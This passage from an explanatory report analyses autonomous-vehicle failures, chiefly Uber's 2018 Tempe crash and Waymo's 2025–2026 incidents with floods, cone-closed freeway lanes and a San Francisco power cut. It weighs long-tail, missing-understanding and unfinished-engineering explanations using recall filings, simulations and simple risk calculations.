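A simple alternative would be to brake for anything in the car's path, whatever its label. The table shows results for this rule and for a version that also responds to objects heading into the path. The calculations use the speeds in the log and assume that the pedestrian walked straight at 1.7 metres a second and that the sensors' position data was accurate. The half-second delay covers both the software and the brakes. The last column ignores the car's planned slowing for its turn.

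| When braking is triggered | Delay | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object enters the lane: 1.5 s before impact, 28 m away | None | Full, 0.92 g | Stops about 7 m short |
| Same | 0.5 s | Full, 0.92 g | Hits at about 16 mph |
| Same | 0.5 s | Uber's limits | Hits at about 38 mph |
| Object's path leads into the lane: 4.2 s, 80 m away | 0.5 s | Moderate, 0.3 g | Stops in time |

Under a rule of braking only once an unknown object was in the lane, the car would probably have braked too late to stop completely, though full braking would have made the collision much less severe. With Uber's braking limits, the rule would have achieved almost nothing. Moderate braking would have been enough if the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions. The rule therefore needs to cover objects about to enter the path, which means the software must track objects even without labeling them.

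The disadvantage is that the car would brake for more objects, including some that would have stopped at the edge of the lane. But at 80 metres it can brake gently at first and release the brakes if the object stops, so a false alarm would delay it by only a few seconds.

In a more detailed test, Volvo simulated its own factory system with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, it slowed the car enough for her to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

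These results may be somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit for the pedestrian function. Volvo rated that function to cut speed by at most 28 mph, which would leave the car moving at about 15 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The factory system would very likely have helped.

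### Uber's changes and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. According to the NTSB, it had changed the software in several ways:

- It kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when it could only soften a collision.
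- Deceleration could grow four times as fast, at 20 m/s² per second, which reduces the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. A new safety department took over training and operational safety.

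At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software to assess the changes. This version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

The replay shows that the original sensors had collected enough data to prevent the crash. It is weaker evidence about the new software's general ability, since Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had studied for up to six months. It also does not show which software change improved the result. Because the new version labeled the pedestrian correctly, the replay did not test whether keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions would have been enough if the label had been wrong.

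Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but this was at speeds of up to 25 mph. At 25 mph the braking distance is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to brake hard.

### Detecting obstacles without a label

A more general solution is to detect whether a space is occupied before identifying what is in it. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is occupied. The planner can then avoid an occupied cube whether it contains a pedestrian, a bicycle or something the software has never encountered.

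A typical research grid has 640,000 cubes, each 40 centimetres wide, and reaches 40 metres from the car in every horizontal direction. Herzberg and her bicycle, seen side-on, would have filled more than a dozen cubes, while a box 20 centimetres wide fills an eighth of one. The grid's range is also a limit, because a car at 45 mph with a half-second delay before braking needs almost 40 metres to stop on an ordinary dry road. The car would need to brake as soon as an obstacle appeared at the edge of the grid.

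Many occupancy models still depend on labels because they learn to sort cubes into known categories and free space. *LOC* (2025) shows such a model assigning an unfamiliar object either to a known category or to free space. A wrong category may lead to a wrong prediction, as in Tempe, but labeling the object as free space removes it from the model's output altogether. *LOC* uses language to help a model distinguish unknown objects from the classes it has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) adds artificial objects to driving scenes to test whether a model detects them, though real debris may look different.

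False alarms remain the main problem with braking for every occupied cube. A strip 40 metres long, 2 metres wide and 2 metres high contains 2,500 cubes. If the software updates them ten times a second and wrongly marks one in a million as occupied, it will report a false obstacle about every 40 seconds. Requiring the same cube to be marked twice in a row would reduce this to about once in 15 months of continuous driving, if the errors were independent. Real errors often persist, for example when steam hangs over a manhole, so the actual gain would be smaller. But at 45 mph the car would travel only 2 metres while waiting for the second check, compared with about 19 metres during Uber's one-second suppression of braking.

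Some companies add a separate emergency system. According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox's robotaxis have a collision checker that uses its own perception system and can reject a path the main software has planned. A Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a system that works directly on raw sensor data and uses both geometric methods and deep learning to detect obstacles along the intended path. Geometric methods can detect an obstacle without identifying it. The checker still cannot detect an object that none of the car's sensors pick up.

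Zoox (2026) acknowledges in its safety framework that a risk measure based on severity and likelihood does not adequately cover rare collision-avoidance cases. The company therefore also uses a set of test scenarios in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver.

Modern systems can still lose track of people. In May 2025 Zoox recalled its vehicles because, when stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second, they could lose track of a person lying right beside them and drive off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says this could happen only in rare scenarios and was highly unlikely at higher speeds.

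## Floods, closed lanes and a power cut: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove into flooded streets and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones. During a power cut in San Francisco, they stopped at junctions because the traffic signals were dark. The Uber car in Tempe had misjudged a person in its path, but these failures happened with nothing standing in the lane.

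### Water of unknown depth

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its sensors could not show how deep the water was.

The smooth surface of a flood, like a film of meltwater, reflects much of a lidar's laser light away from the car. For a sensor 2 metres above the road, the water reflects about half the light that hits it 20 metres ahead and nearly four fifths at 50 metres. The rest enters the water, and even clear water 30 centimetres deep absorbs more than 99 percent of the light from a 905-nanometre lidar on its way to the bottom and back.

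Water usually leaves a gap in the lidar point cloud, whether it is deep or only a film. Ripples and floating leaves return some light, but that light only shows where the surface is. Radar doesn't reach the bottom either, and a camera records reflected sky or brown water.

Lidar beams stop at the surface of water or bounce off it, so a flooded underpass looks much like a puddle. Lidar has similar trouble judging the depth of potholes and open manholes. Floodwater can hide an open manhole from human drivers too.

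A few centimetres of depth make a large difference to the car. Treat it as a flat-bottomed box with mass M and floor area A. If the water rises a height h above the underside, the weight left on the tyres is

W = (M − ρAh)g

where ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. For a 2,200-kilogram car 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, every 10 centimetres of water above the underside takes away about 40 percent of the weight on the tyres, and with it 40 percent of the grip. If the underside is 20 centimetres above the road, the car floats in about 45 centimetres of water, at least until enough water leaks in.

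At 40 mph a car needs about 42 metres to stop on a wet road, so it has to start braking at least that far from the water. It is sensible for the car to slow down for a better look, but it shouldn't drive on without knowing whether the water is too deep. If a needless stop costs $150, as in the example with the birds, and a flooded car costs $50,000, the car should stop even for a 0.3 percent chance that the water is too deep.

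The software could estimate the depth from the water's edge and the prior map. Still water is level, and lidar works well on the dry road at the edge. If the map puts the road surface there 60 centimetres above the lowest point of the dip, the water at that lowest point is about 60 centimetres deep, enough to float the car. This fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, or if the water is flowing fast enough for its surface to slope. Kerbs and parked cars provide a rougher check, since water that hides a 15-centimetre kerb is at least that deep.

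### The flood recall and the November storms

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio incident and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. News reports rounded this to nearly 4,000, which makes the recall easy to confuse with a June recall of 3,871 vehicles over closed lanes. The Los Angeles Times refers to several cars on flooded Texas roads, but NHTSA's published chronology lists only the April incident.

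Waymo's first remedy was to narrow its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This did not change what a car would do if it still met deep water. In a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required the company to describe it in an amended report.

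Later in May, another Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the Atlanta incident as a failure after a software update, but the recall papers describe the April change as limits on where and when the cars could drive. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect. When the prediction is wrong, the car has to respond to the water on its own, and Waymo was still working on that response.

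By November the cars were making a different mistake, stopping in traffic. As heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the 18th, one Waymo stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk and other drivers had to go around it. Another sat in the road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo then suspended service and said it would resume when "road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget.

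Stopping is usually safer than driving into deep water, so this may be an improvement on April. But a flooded crosswalk is a poor place to stop, because the water may keep rising around the passengers and the car blocks a street that an ambulance or fire engine may need.

Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before a storm. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, which expected heavy rain and unusually high tides. Waymo said it wanted to keep transit corridors clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times.

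### Lanes closed by cones

A closed freeway lane is harder to recognise than a flood in one respect, because the road surface is good. The prior map shows an ordinary lane, and the sensors detect nothing in it. If the cones stand 20 metres apart, a car 4.7 metres long fits easily through the gap, and an occupancy model correctly marks the space between the cones as free. To stay out of the lane, the software has to treat the separate cones as one continuous barrier.

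Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and by November 2026 it had reported at least 24 cases of its cars entering closed ramps or lanes.

| Date in 2026 | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
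| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones |

The first 13 entries led to the June recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The second cause is easiest to understand as a comparison of penalties. Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that the cones close the lane, and its engineers have set the penalty for entering a construction zone at 10 units. Entering then has an expected penalty of 6. If another car is merging closely and staying in lane has an expected penalty of 8, the planner will steer between the cones. Better recognition could keep the car out by raising the 60 percent, as could better priorities by raising the 10.

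One passenger's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Just before the car entered the zone, he said, the lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place", according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

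The June software update addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it might be inside a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistance staff could do more to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the fleet on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

More Waymo cars entered closed lanes in October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the filing for the next recall, 26E086, which lists eight entries by 6 November. Waymo narrowed its operating limits again that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) also counts 11 entries since 1 October. The recall covers all of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers, and Waymo was still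 working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

At October's rate, Waymo could have expected about 0.6 entries in the three days after it narrowed the limits. There were three, but all on one day, and all three cars may have entered the same closure. The count is too small to show that the limits had no effect, but it does show that they were not enough.

The same clustering appears in the spring, when 13 entries happened on only three days. Cars with the same software and map tend to make the same mistake at the same place. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, other Waymos on that road are likely to do so too, which is less true of human drivers. The company could therefore close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a construction zone there.

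*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman's response to the June recall, argues that a company whose top priority was safety would have started investigating after the first entry on 11 April. By the time Waymo's safety committee began its review on 20 April, five more cars had driven past closure signs. Stopping earlier might have prevented those five incidents. Koopman acknowledges that Waymo may have begun investigating sooner without saying so.

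### California's freeway order

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment present. A DMV spokesman said the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). One of those incidents was the attempt to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

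In the other case, three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV dates this to 5 November, according to Kelety, so the three cars were probably among the eight in the recall filing. The filing also has a separate group of three, dated 9 November, which could be the same cars if one of the dates is wrong.

The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News. The DMV gave no timetable. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It has continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

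Waymo replied that none of the encounters on Route 101 had involved an injury or collision, and it later said the same of all the closed-lane events in the November recall. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months, but the absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring. By the 3/n rule, 11 entries without a collision suggest that fewer than about one in four such entries would lead to a collision.

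For people working on a freeway, a risk close to that limit would be far too high. A car at 65 mph needs about 76 metres to stop on a dry road, and a worker inside a closed lane has little reason to expect traffic. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about the loss of eye contact with a driver, because eye contact often prevents such accidents. The DMV was right to act before someone was hurt, since waiting for a collision would have meant testing the cars' safety on road crews.

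### When every car asks for help at once

Earlier, in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Many Waymos requested remote assistance at about the same time, and stationary cars blocked city streets until the company paused its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the blockages to cars that could not drive without working signals.

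California drivers must treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. This rule is simple, but reliably detecting that a signal is dark is harder for the software. If it finds no colour where the prior map places the lamp, the power may have failed, but sun glare may also be affecting the camera or a truck may be hiding the lamp. Treating the signal as a stop sign would be dangerous if it were actually red and cross traffic had a green light.

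Asking a person works very well when a single car meets an odd junction. The person looks at the camera images and answers, which delays the car by perhaps half a minute. This works because requests from different cars normally come at different times. If 300 cars each need help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, two or three people can nearly keep up, and with 20 people, somebody would almost always be free.

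In a power cut the requests all have the same cause, so they arrive together. Suppose N cars are driving in the blacked-out area. Each drives for a time d between dark junctions and requests help at every one, and c people each take a time τ to answer. Once all the staff are busy, the average wait before somebody begins to answer is

T = Nτ/c − (d + τ)

If 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, and cars drive for two minutes between junctions, 100 cars cause almost no delay. With 300 cars, each waits about five minutes at every junction, even though all the cars and staff are working normally. At any moment, about 200 cars are standing in the road waiting for an answer.

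The real situation could easily be worse than this, because a waiting Waymo can trap other cars behind it, including other Waymos, which may then request help too. A power cut can also weaken the mobile networks that carry the requests.

Stopping, like asking for help, causes more trouble when many cars do it at once. One car that reaches a minimal risk condition at the side of a street inconveniences a few people, but two hundred cars that stop within a few minutes can block a neighbourhood's streets, even if each stops in the safest place available. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once, as they would test whether slush can blind several sensors together.

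Hiring more people would help but would be expensive. In the example, keeping up with 300 cars would take 60 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be much cheaper for Waymo to share the answers, so that once a person has confirmed that the traffic lights at a junction are out, every car nearby is told. If 100 junctions had lost power, 20 staff would have 100 questions to answer instead of thousands, and could finish in two and a half minutes.

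The danger is that a wrong answer would also reach every car. Power may return to a junction a minute after someone marks it as dark, so a car should always follow a lit signal rather than the shared message. With that precaution, the fleet's common software is an advantage, because one answer can help hundreds of cars.

### What each remedy achieves and costs

Better perception is the only remedy that lets the cars keep working in difficult conditions, but it is slow and hard for outsiders to check. Waymo needed nearly a month after the May entries to begin installing its construction-zone software, and its cars still had trouble with closed lanes in the autumn. Better detection can also create new problems if the car can't respond well to what it detects. A car that recognises deep water but can only stop in front of it will block the road, so it must also be able to turn round or take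 another route.

Narrowing the operating limits is much faster. Waymo applied its first flood limits within hours of the San Antonio incident. How well such limits work depends largely on what the company excludes. A ban on all freeways is easy to apply because the map shows which roads are freeways, and that rarely changes. To keep cars away from closed lanes or flooded roads, the company has to know where they are, and a road crew can close a lane with cones in minutes. The entries on 9 November and the flood incident in Atlanta both happened under limits of this second kind.

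The broad exclusion makes trips longer. A 20-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at 100 km/h but 40 minutes at 30 km/h. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* points out that the delay is greatest on trips to the airport or between distant districts. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before Waymo's cars could use freeways, according to eWeek. The exclusion also means fewer rides per car and moves driving to streets with more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, which may reduce the safety benefit.

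Suspending the service removes the risk almost completely, provided the cars are off the road in time. On 18 November Waymo stopped after cars had become stuck, but on 23 November it stopped before dawn, when fewer people would have been travelling, and it could notify riders through the app. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, an early pause cancels trips unnecessarily. Waymo serves more than 70,000 trips a day across its cities, so even if the Bay Area accounts for only a fifth of them, a day's pause cancels about 14,000. If the storm does arrive, some of those passengers will drive themselves through it.

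Pausing service early when a storm is forecast is probably the best choice until Waymo can show that its cars handle flooded streets. An early pause would not have prevented the trouble during the December 2025 power cut, because power cuts usually come without warning. By the time the company suspends service, hundreds of cars may already be on the road, and each still has to get through several junctions without working traffic lights before it can park.

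## Why such failures recur: the competing explanations

Researchers and companies disagree about why self-driving cars keep failing in unusual conditions. Some blame the number of rare events. Others think the software lacks an understanding of people and the physical world, while the companies mostly treat the failures as engineering problems they haven't finished solving. One way to compare these views is to identify, for each failure, the fact the car most needed and where in the system that fact was lost.

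### Where each car lost the decisive fact

| Case | Decisive fact | What happened to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy street, Ann Arbor, 2013 | Where the lane was | Outside what the sensors could show; a map supplied it | Measured in an experiment |
| Roadside officer, 2014 | The wave meant "stop" | Software detected a person but ignored the gesture | Urmson's description |
| Open manhole, 2014 | There was a hole ahead | Sensors barely registered it until close | Urmson's description, geometry |
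| Volvo and kangaroos, 2017 | The animal's distance | Software detected the animal but misjudged the distance | Volvo's account |
| Tempe, 2018 | Herzberg was crossing | Software misclassified her and discarded her earlier positions | Car's logs |
| Tesla in glare and fog | A vehicle or person was ahead | Cameras lost it or never showed it, and any warning came late | NHTSA's investigation, still open |
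| KitKat, 2025 | A cat was under the car | Software forgot him or never detected him | Unknown |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | The signals were dark | Cars probably noticed, but needed remote help all at once | Press accounts |
| San Antonio flood, 2026 | The water's depth | Outside what the sensors could show | Waymo's filing |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | The cones closed the lane | Software missed this or gave it too little weight | Waymo's filing, tentative |
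| Austin officer, 2026 | The order to stop still held | Software understood it, then apparently forgot it | Inferred from the filing |
| Interstate 280, 2026 | Patrol cars had closed every lane | Software probably missed the meaning of their movement | Inferred from video |

In seven of the twelve cases, the sensors probably delivered enough information, but the software lost or misused it. In four they did not, and KitKat's case could belong to either group. These proportions can't be generalized to all self-driving cars, because most of the cases became known through a regulator, a recall or a video. Still, they suggest that many such failures would continue even with better sensors.

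### Koopman's argument from the long tail

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. He argues that there are too many rare events for any company to encounter and fix them all.

Koopman (2018) illustrated this at a NASA workshop with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises.

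- If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the engineers see each kind about ten times. With luck, they fix them all.
- If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers see only about 1 percent of them. Fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Testing at first turns up one surprise per million miles in both cases, but in the second case a billion miles of driving and fixing achieves almost nothing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) presents this as a limit on the simple method of driving until something fails and then fixing it.

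Some surprises are strange objects, but many are new combinations of ordinary ones. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. At the worker's sign, it should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which any decent training set includes. A thousand familiar elements can form about 166 million combinations of three.

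The weak point in his argument is his definition of an edge case. He includes anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it has met an edge case. On that definition, no failure could count against the theory. The definition also covers situations that are common on the road. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi failures, such as those around school buses, happen too often to be edge cases in the usual sense.

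The version with two imaginary cases is more useful because a company could test it against its own records.

### Estimating what the cars have not met yet

The Good-Turing estimate is a way to measure how much of the tail is still unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded N unusual encounters, and n₁ of them are of kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly

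P(new) ≈ n₁/N

If 400 of 10,000 encounters are of kinds seen once, about 4 percent of the next encounters will be new.

This works because each of the 10,000 encounters can be compared with the other 9,999 as if it had come last. The 400 whose kind occurred only once have no match among the others, so 4 percent would have been new. If conditions stay the same, the next encounter should have about a 4 percent chance of being a new kind.

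The estimate differs greatly between Koopman's two cases. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the test would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be about 99 percent. With 100 kinds, each would appear about ten times, almost certainly none would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero.

Waymo's public data covers crashes and miles but not unusual encounters that ended well, so outsiders can't make this calculation. Even with the data, the result would depend on how finely engineers sort encounters. For example, a person pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk at night could count as a new kind of encounter or as another pedestrian. New kinds could also appear more often after a move to another city. The estimate covers only how often new kinds appear, not how dangerous they are.

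Having met something once may not be enough either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to cover kinds with too few examples for reliable performance, not only those with none. Suppose that, in addition to the 400 kinds seen once, the fleet has seen 150 kinds twice. The standard formula for kinds seen at most once is

(n₁ + 2n₂)/N = (400 + 300)/10,000

where n₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. On this stricter standard, 7 percent of future encounters would fall in the blind spot. The paper applies its method to sensing devices, not cars, but the calculation is the same.

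### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Deaths are also rare, which raises a similar problem. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, a US research institute, worked out how far a car would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn is 3, which gives the 3/n rule.

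Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The required distance is therefore

n = 3/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles, and would have to do so without a single death. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require data from about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

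These distances no longer look impossible. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million driverless miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take a little over 40 years. A fleet ten times larger would need about four years. But the software changes during that time, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the later cars. According to Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Koopman has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates.

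### The argument from missing understanding

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks starts from ordinary streets in his neighbourhood of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Many are one-way and so narrow that one stopped vehicle blocks them. Brooks argues that the right response depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A driver behind a garbage truck should take the next side street, because the truck will stop again after a few yards, but it makes sense to follow a delivery truck, which probably won't. A gentle toot may move a driver who is texting, but it would be rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car.

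A camera can record the truck, but the driver also has to know what garbage collectors and delivery drivers do. Brooks makes a similar point about authority, since the person waving at a car may be a police officer, a polite pedestrian or a teenager playing a prank. When roadworks once closed the only legal way out of his street, he left by driving the wrong way down a one-way street. A driverless car that never broke a rule would have been stuck there, and so would any that arrived later.

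Brooks also doubted that any neural network of the time could follow an officer sorting out a jam by pointing to who should go first, second and third. Waymo's cars have since learned to follow simpler hand signals, so part of what he described was learnable. The Austin car even interpreted the officer's order correctly, but then apparently failed to retain it.

Other critics make the argument about learned software in general. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* compares driving software with language models. Both choose the next output by statistical reasoning, and the article argues that neither can understand a situation or consider factors it has not observed. Its example is a car that suddenly brakes for a shadow.

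Koopman gives an example of an unobserved factor. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. The gap between them looked wide enough to drive through, but something seemed odd, so he slowed down. He noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs and concluded that it was straining against a leash too thin for him to see. Driving through the gap would have dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road. A car could draw the same conclusion only if its software related the dog's posture to the forces acting on it.

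This explanation fits the traffic break on Interstate 280 and the woman reaching for KitKat particularly well. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test site, told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or disengage are routine for people. Many of these situations are common, so rarity alone doesn't easily explain the failures.

A lack of understanding explains the Tempe collision much less well. Extending a straight line through two of Herzberg's positions would have predicted the collision, with no knowledge of pedestrians or bicycles. A car also doesn't need to understand floods to compare the water's edge with the heights on its map. And "understanding" may come to mean whatever the cars can't do yet. A fairer test would compare the software's responses with those of human drivers in scenes that engineers devise after the software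 is finished.

The 2025 gesture test by Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer was a small step towards this. General vision-language models did far worse on it than human experts, but they did not drive a car and had no training on the task.

### The argument from unfinished engineering

Waymo answers the question of whether its cars can handle everything a person meets in a lifetime by saying that its driving software has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes, counting both road and simulated miles. At that scale, challenging events, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, happen regularly. The company argues that its crash rate would not be so far below that of human drivers if the software couldn't handle many of them.

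Waymo's mileage figures partly support this. The company equates 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles each. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would meet a once-in-a-lifetime event about four times a week, which is often enough to learn from. An event that occurs once in a billion miles would still take about five years to appear.

Engineers can simulate such an event as often as they like. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study is good evidence about crashes that people already know how to describe, though Waymo did the research itself.

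The strange behaviour of other road users is harder to simulate. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that current models often fail to produce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly. They propose a shifted power law, in which extreme behaviour becomes rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a deviation of at least six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of at least three. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, doubling the deviation makes it at most eight times rarer. If real behaviour follows a power law, a simulator that uses a bell curve will therefore leave out most of the extreme cases.

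Another hope is that larger learned models will reduce these failures. In an end-to-end system, one trained network does most or all of the work of turning sensor data into a driving path, so engineers need fewer hand-written rules. *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, from Mobileye, which develops such technology, argues that relying on data is a problem because rare situations provide few examples, and because several responses to the same scene may be right, which makes each example less informative. Its analysis uses a simplified model, and its claim that deep networks would do even worse is a conjecture. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, also see the rarity of dangerous events as a major obstacle to deep learning in these cars.

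More training examples may not fix a problem, even a well-known one. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED article, with "It Didn't Work" in its headline, about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes a bad behavior hard to remove because engineers can't easily tell which new data would change it.

Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels unusual driving data, told Tech Brew that carmakers had hoped 99.9 percent reliability would be enough but learned that they need about 99.997 percent. That would cut failures from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 33,000, a difference that may be hard to see in a demonstration.

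### Which explanation fits the repeated failures?

Waymo's recalls are evidence against the view that new kinds of event are the main problem. If that view were right, most failures would be unlike earlier ones. But Waymo's cars entered lanes closed by cones at least 24 times in 2026, and they kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. The company knew about both problems, and neither roadworks nor school buses are rare.

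Unfinished engineering explains these repeats better, as long as it allows for fixes that don't work. It also explains Uber's later success in replaying the Tempe crash. If it is the right explanation, a known kind of failure should become less frequent as work continues. For closed lanes, nobody can check this without knowing how many freeway closures the cars handled correctly before and after the June update.

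The long tail may still matter within each familiar kind of situation. Closures differ in cone spacing, lighting, signs and merging traffic, so software can handle hundreds of them and fail at the next one. On that view, the explanations are more compatible than they seem, because a car that understood what cones are for could treat many different closures as one kind, which would shorten the tail and reduce the data it needs.

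### Can a car tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

A car doesn't need to interpret every scene correctly if it can detect the ones it can't interpret and then stop or ask for help. Koopman therefore considers remote assistance essential, and thinks that handling every rare situation without it is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. But he warns that learned software tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so a car may not detect that it needs help.

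The usual way to detect an unfamiliar input is to compare it with the training data. Koopman describes software that has learned only from dry and wet roads. A frozen road differs so much from both that a simple measure of distance may detect it. A damp road lies between the two, and the software may classify it as fully dry or fully wet without signalling any uncertainty. Unusual combinations of familiar objects are even harder to detect. In the stop-sign example, a detector that checks each object separately finds nothing unusual.

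False alarms limit any such detector. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary scenes. It will raise about 105 false alarms for every real one. If each car meets ten new scenes a minute, a fleet of 1,000 cars will raise 6,000 false alarms an hour. Answering them at 30 seconds each would keep 50 people busy without a break.

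Researchers have begun to test detectors on driving scenes with unfamiliar objects added, as in the 2025 work on occupancy prediction. These tests can show whether a model detects a strange object, but not whether it detects strange behavior by a familiar one, such as a patrol car. Koopman's team found a simpler gap in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included no rainy days or construction zones.

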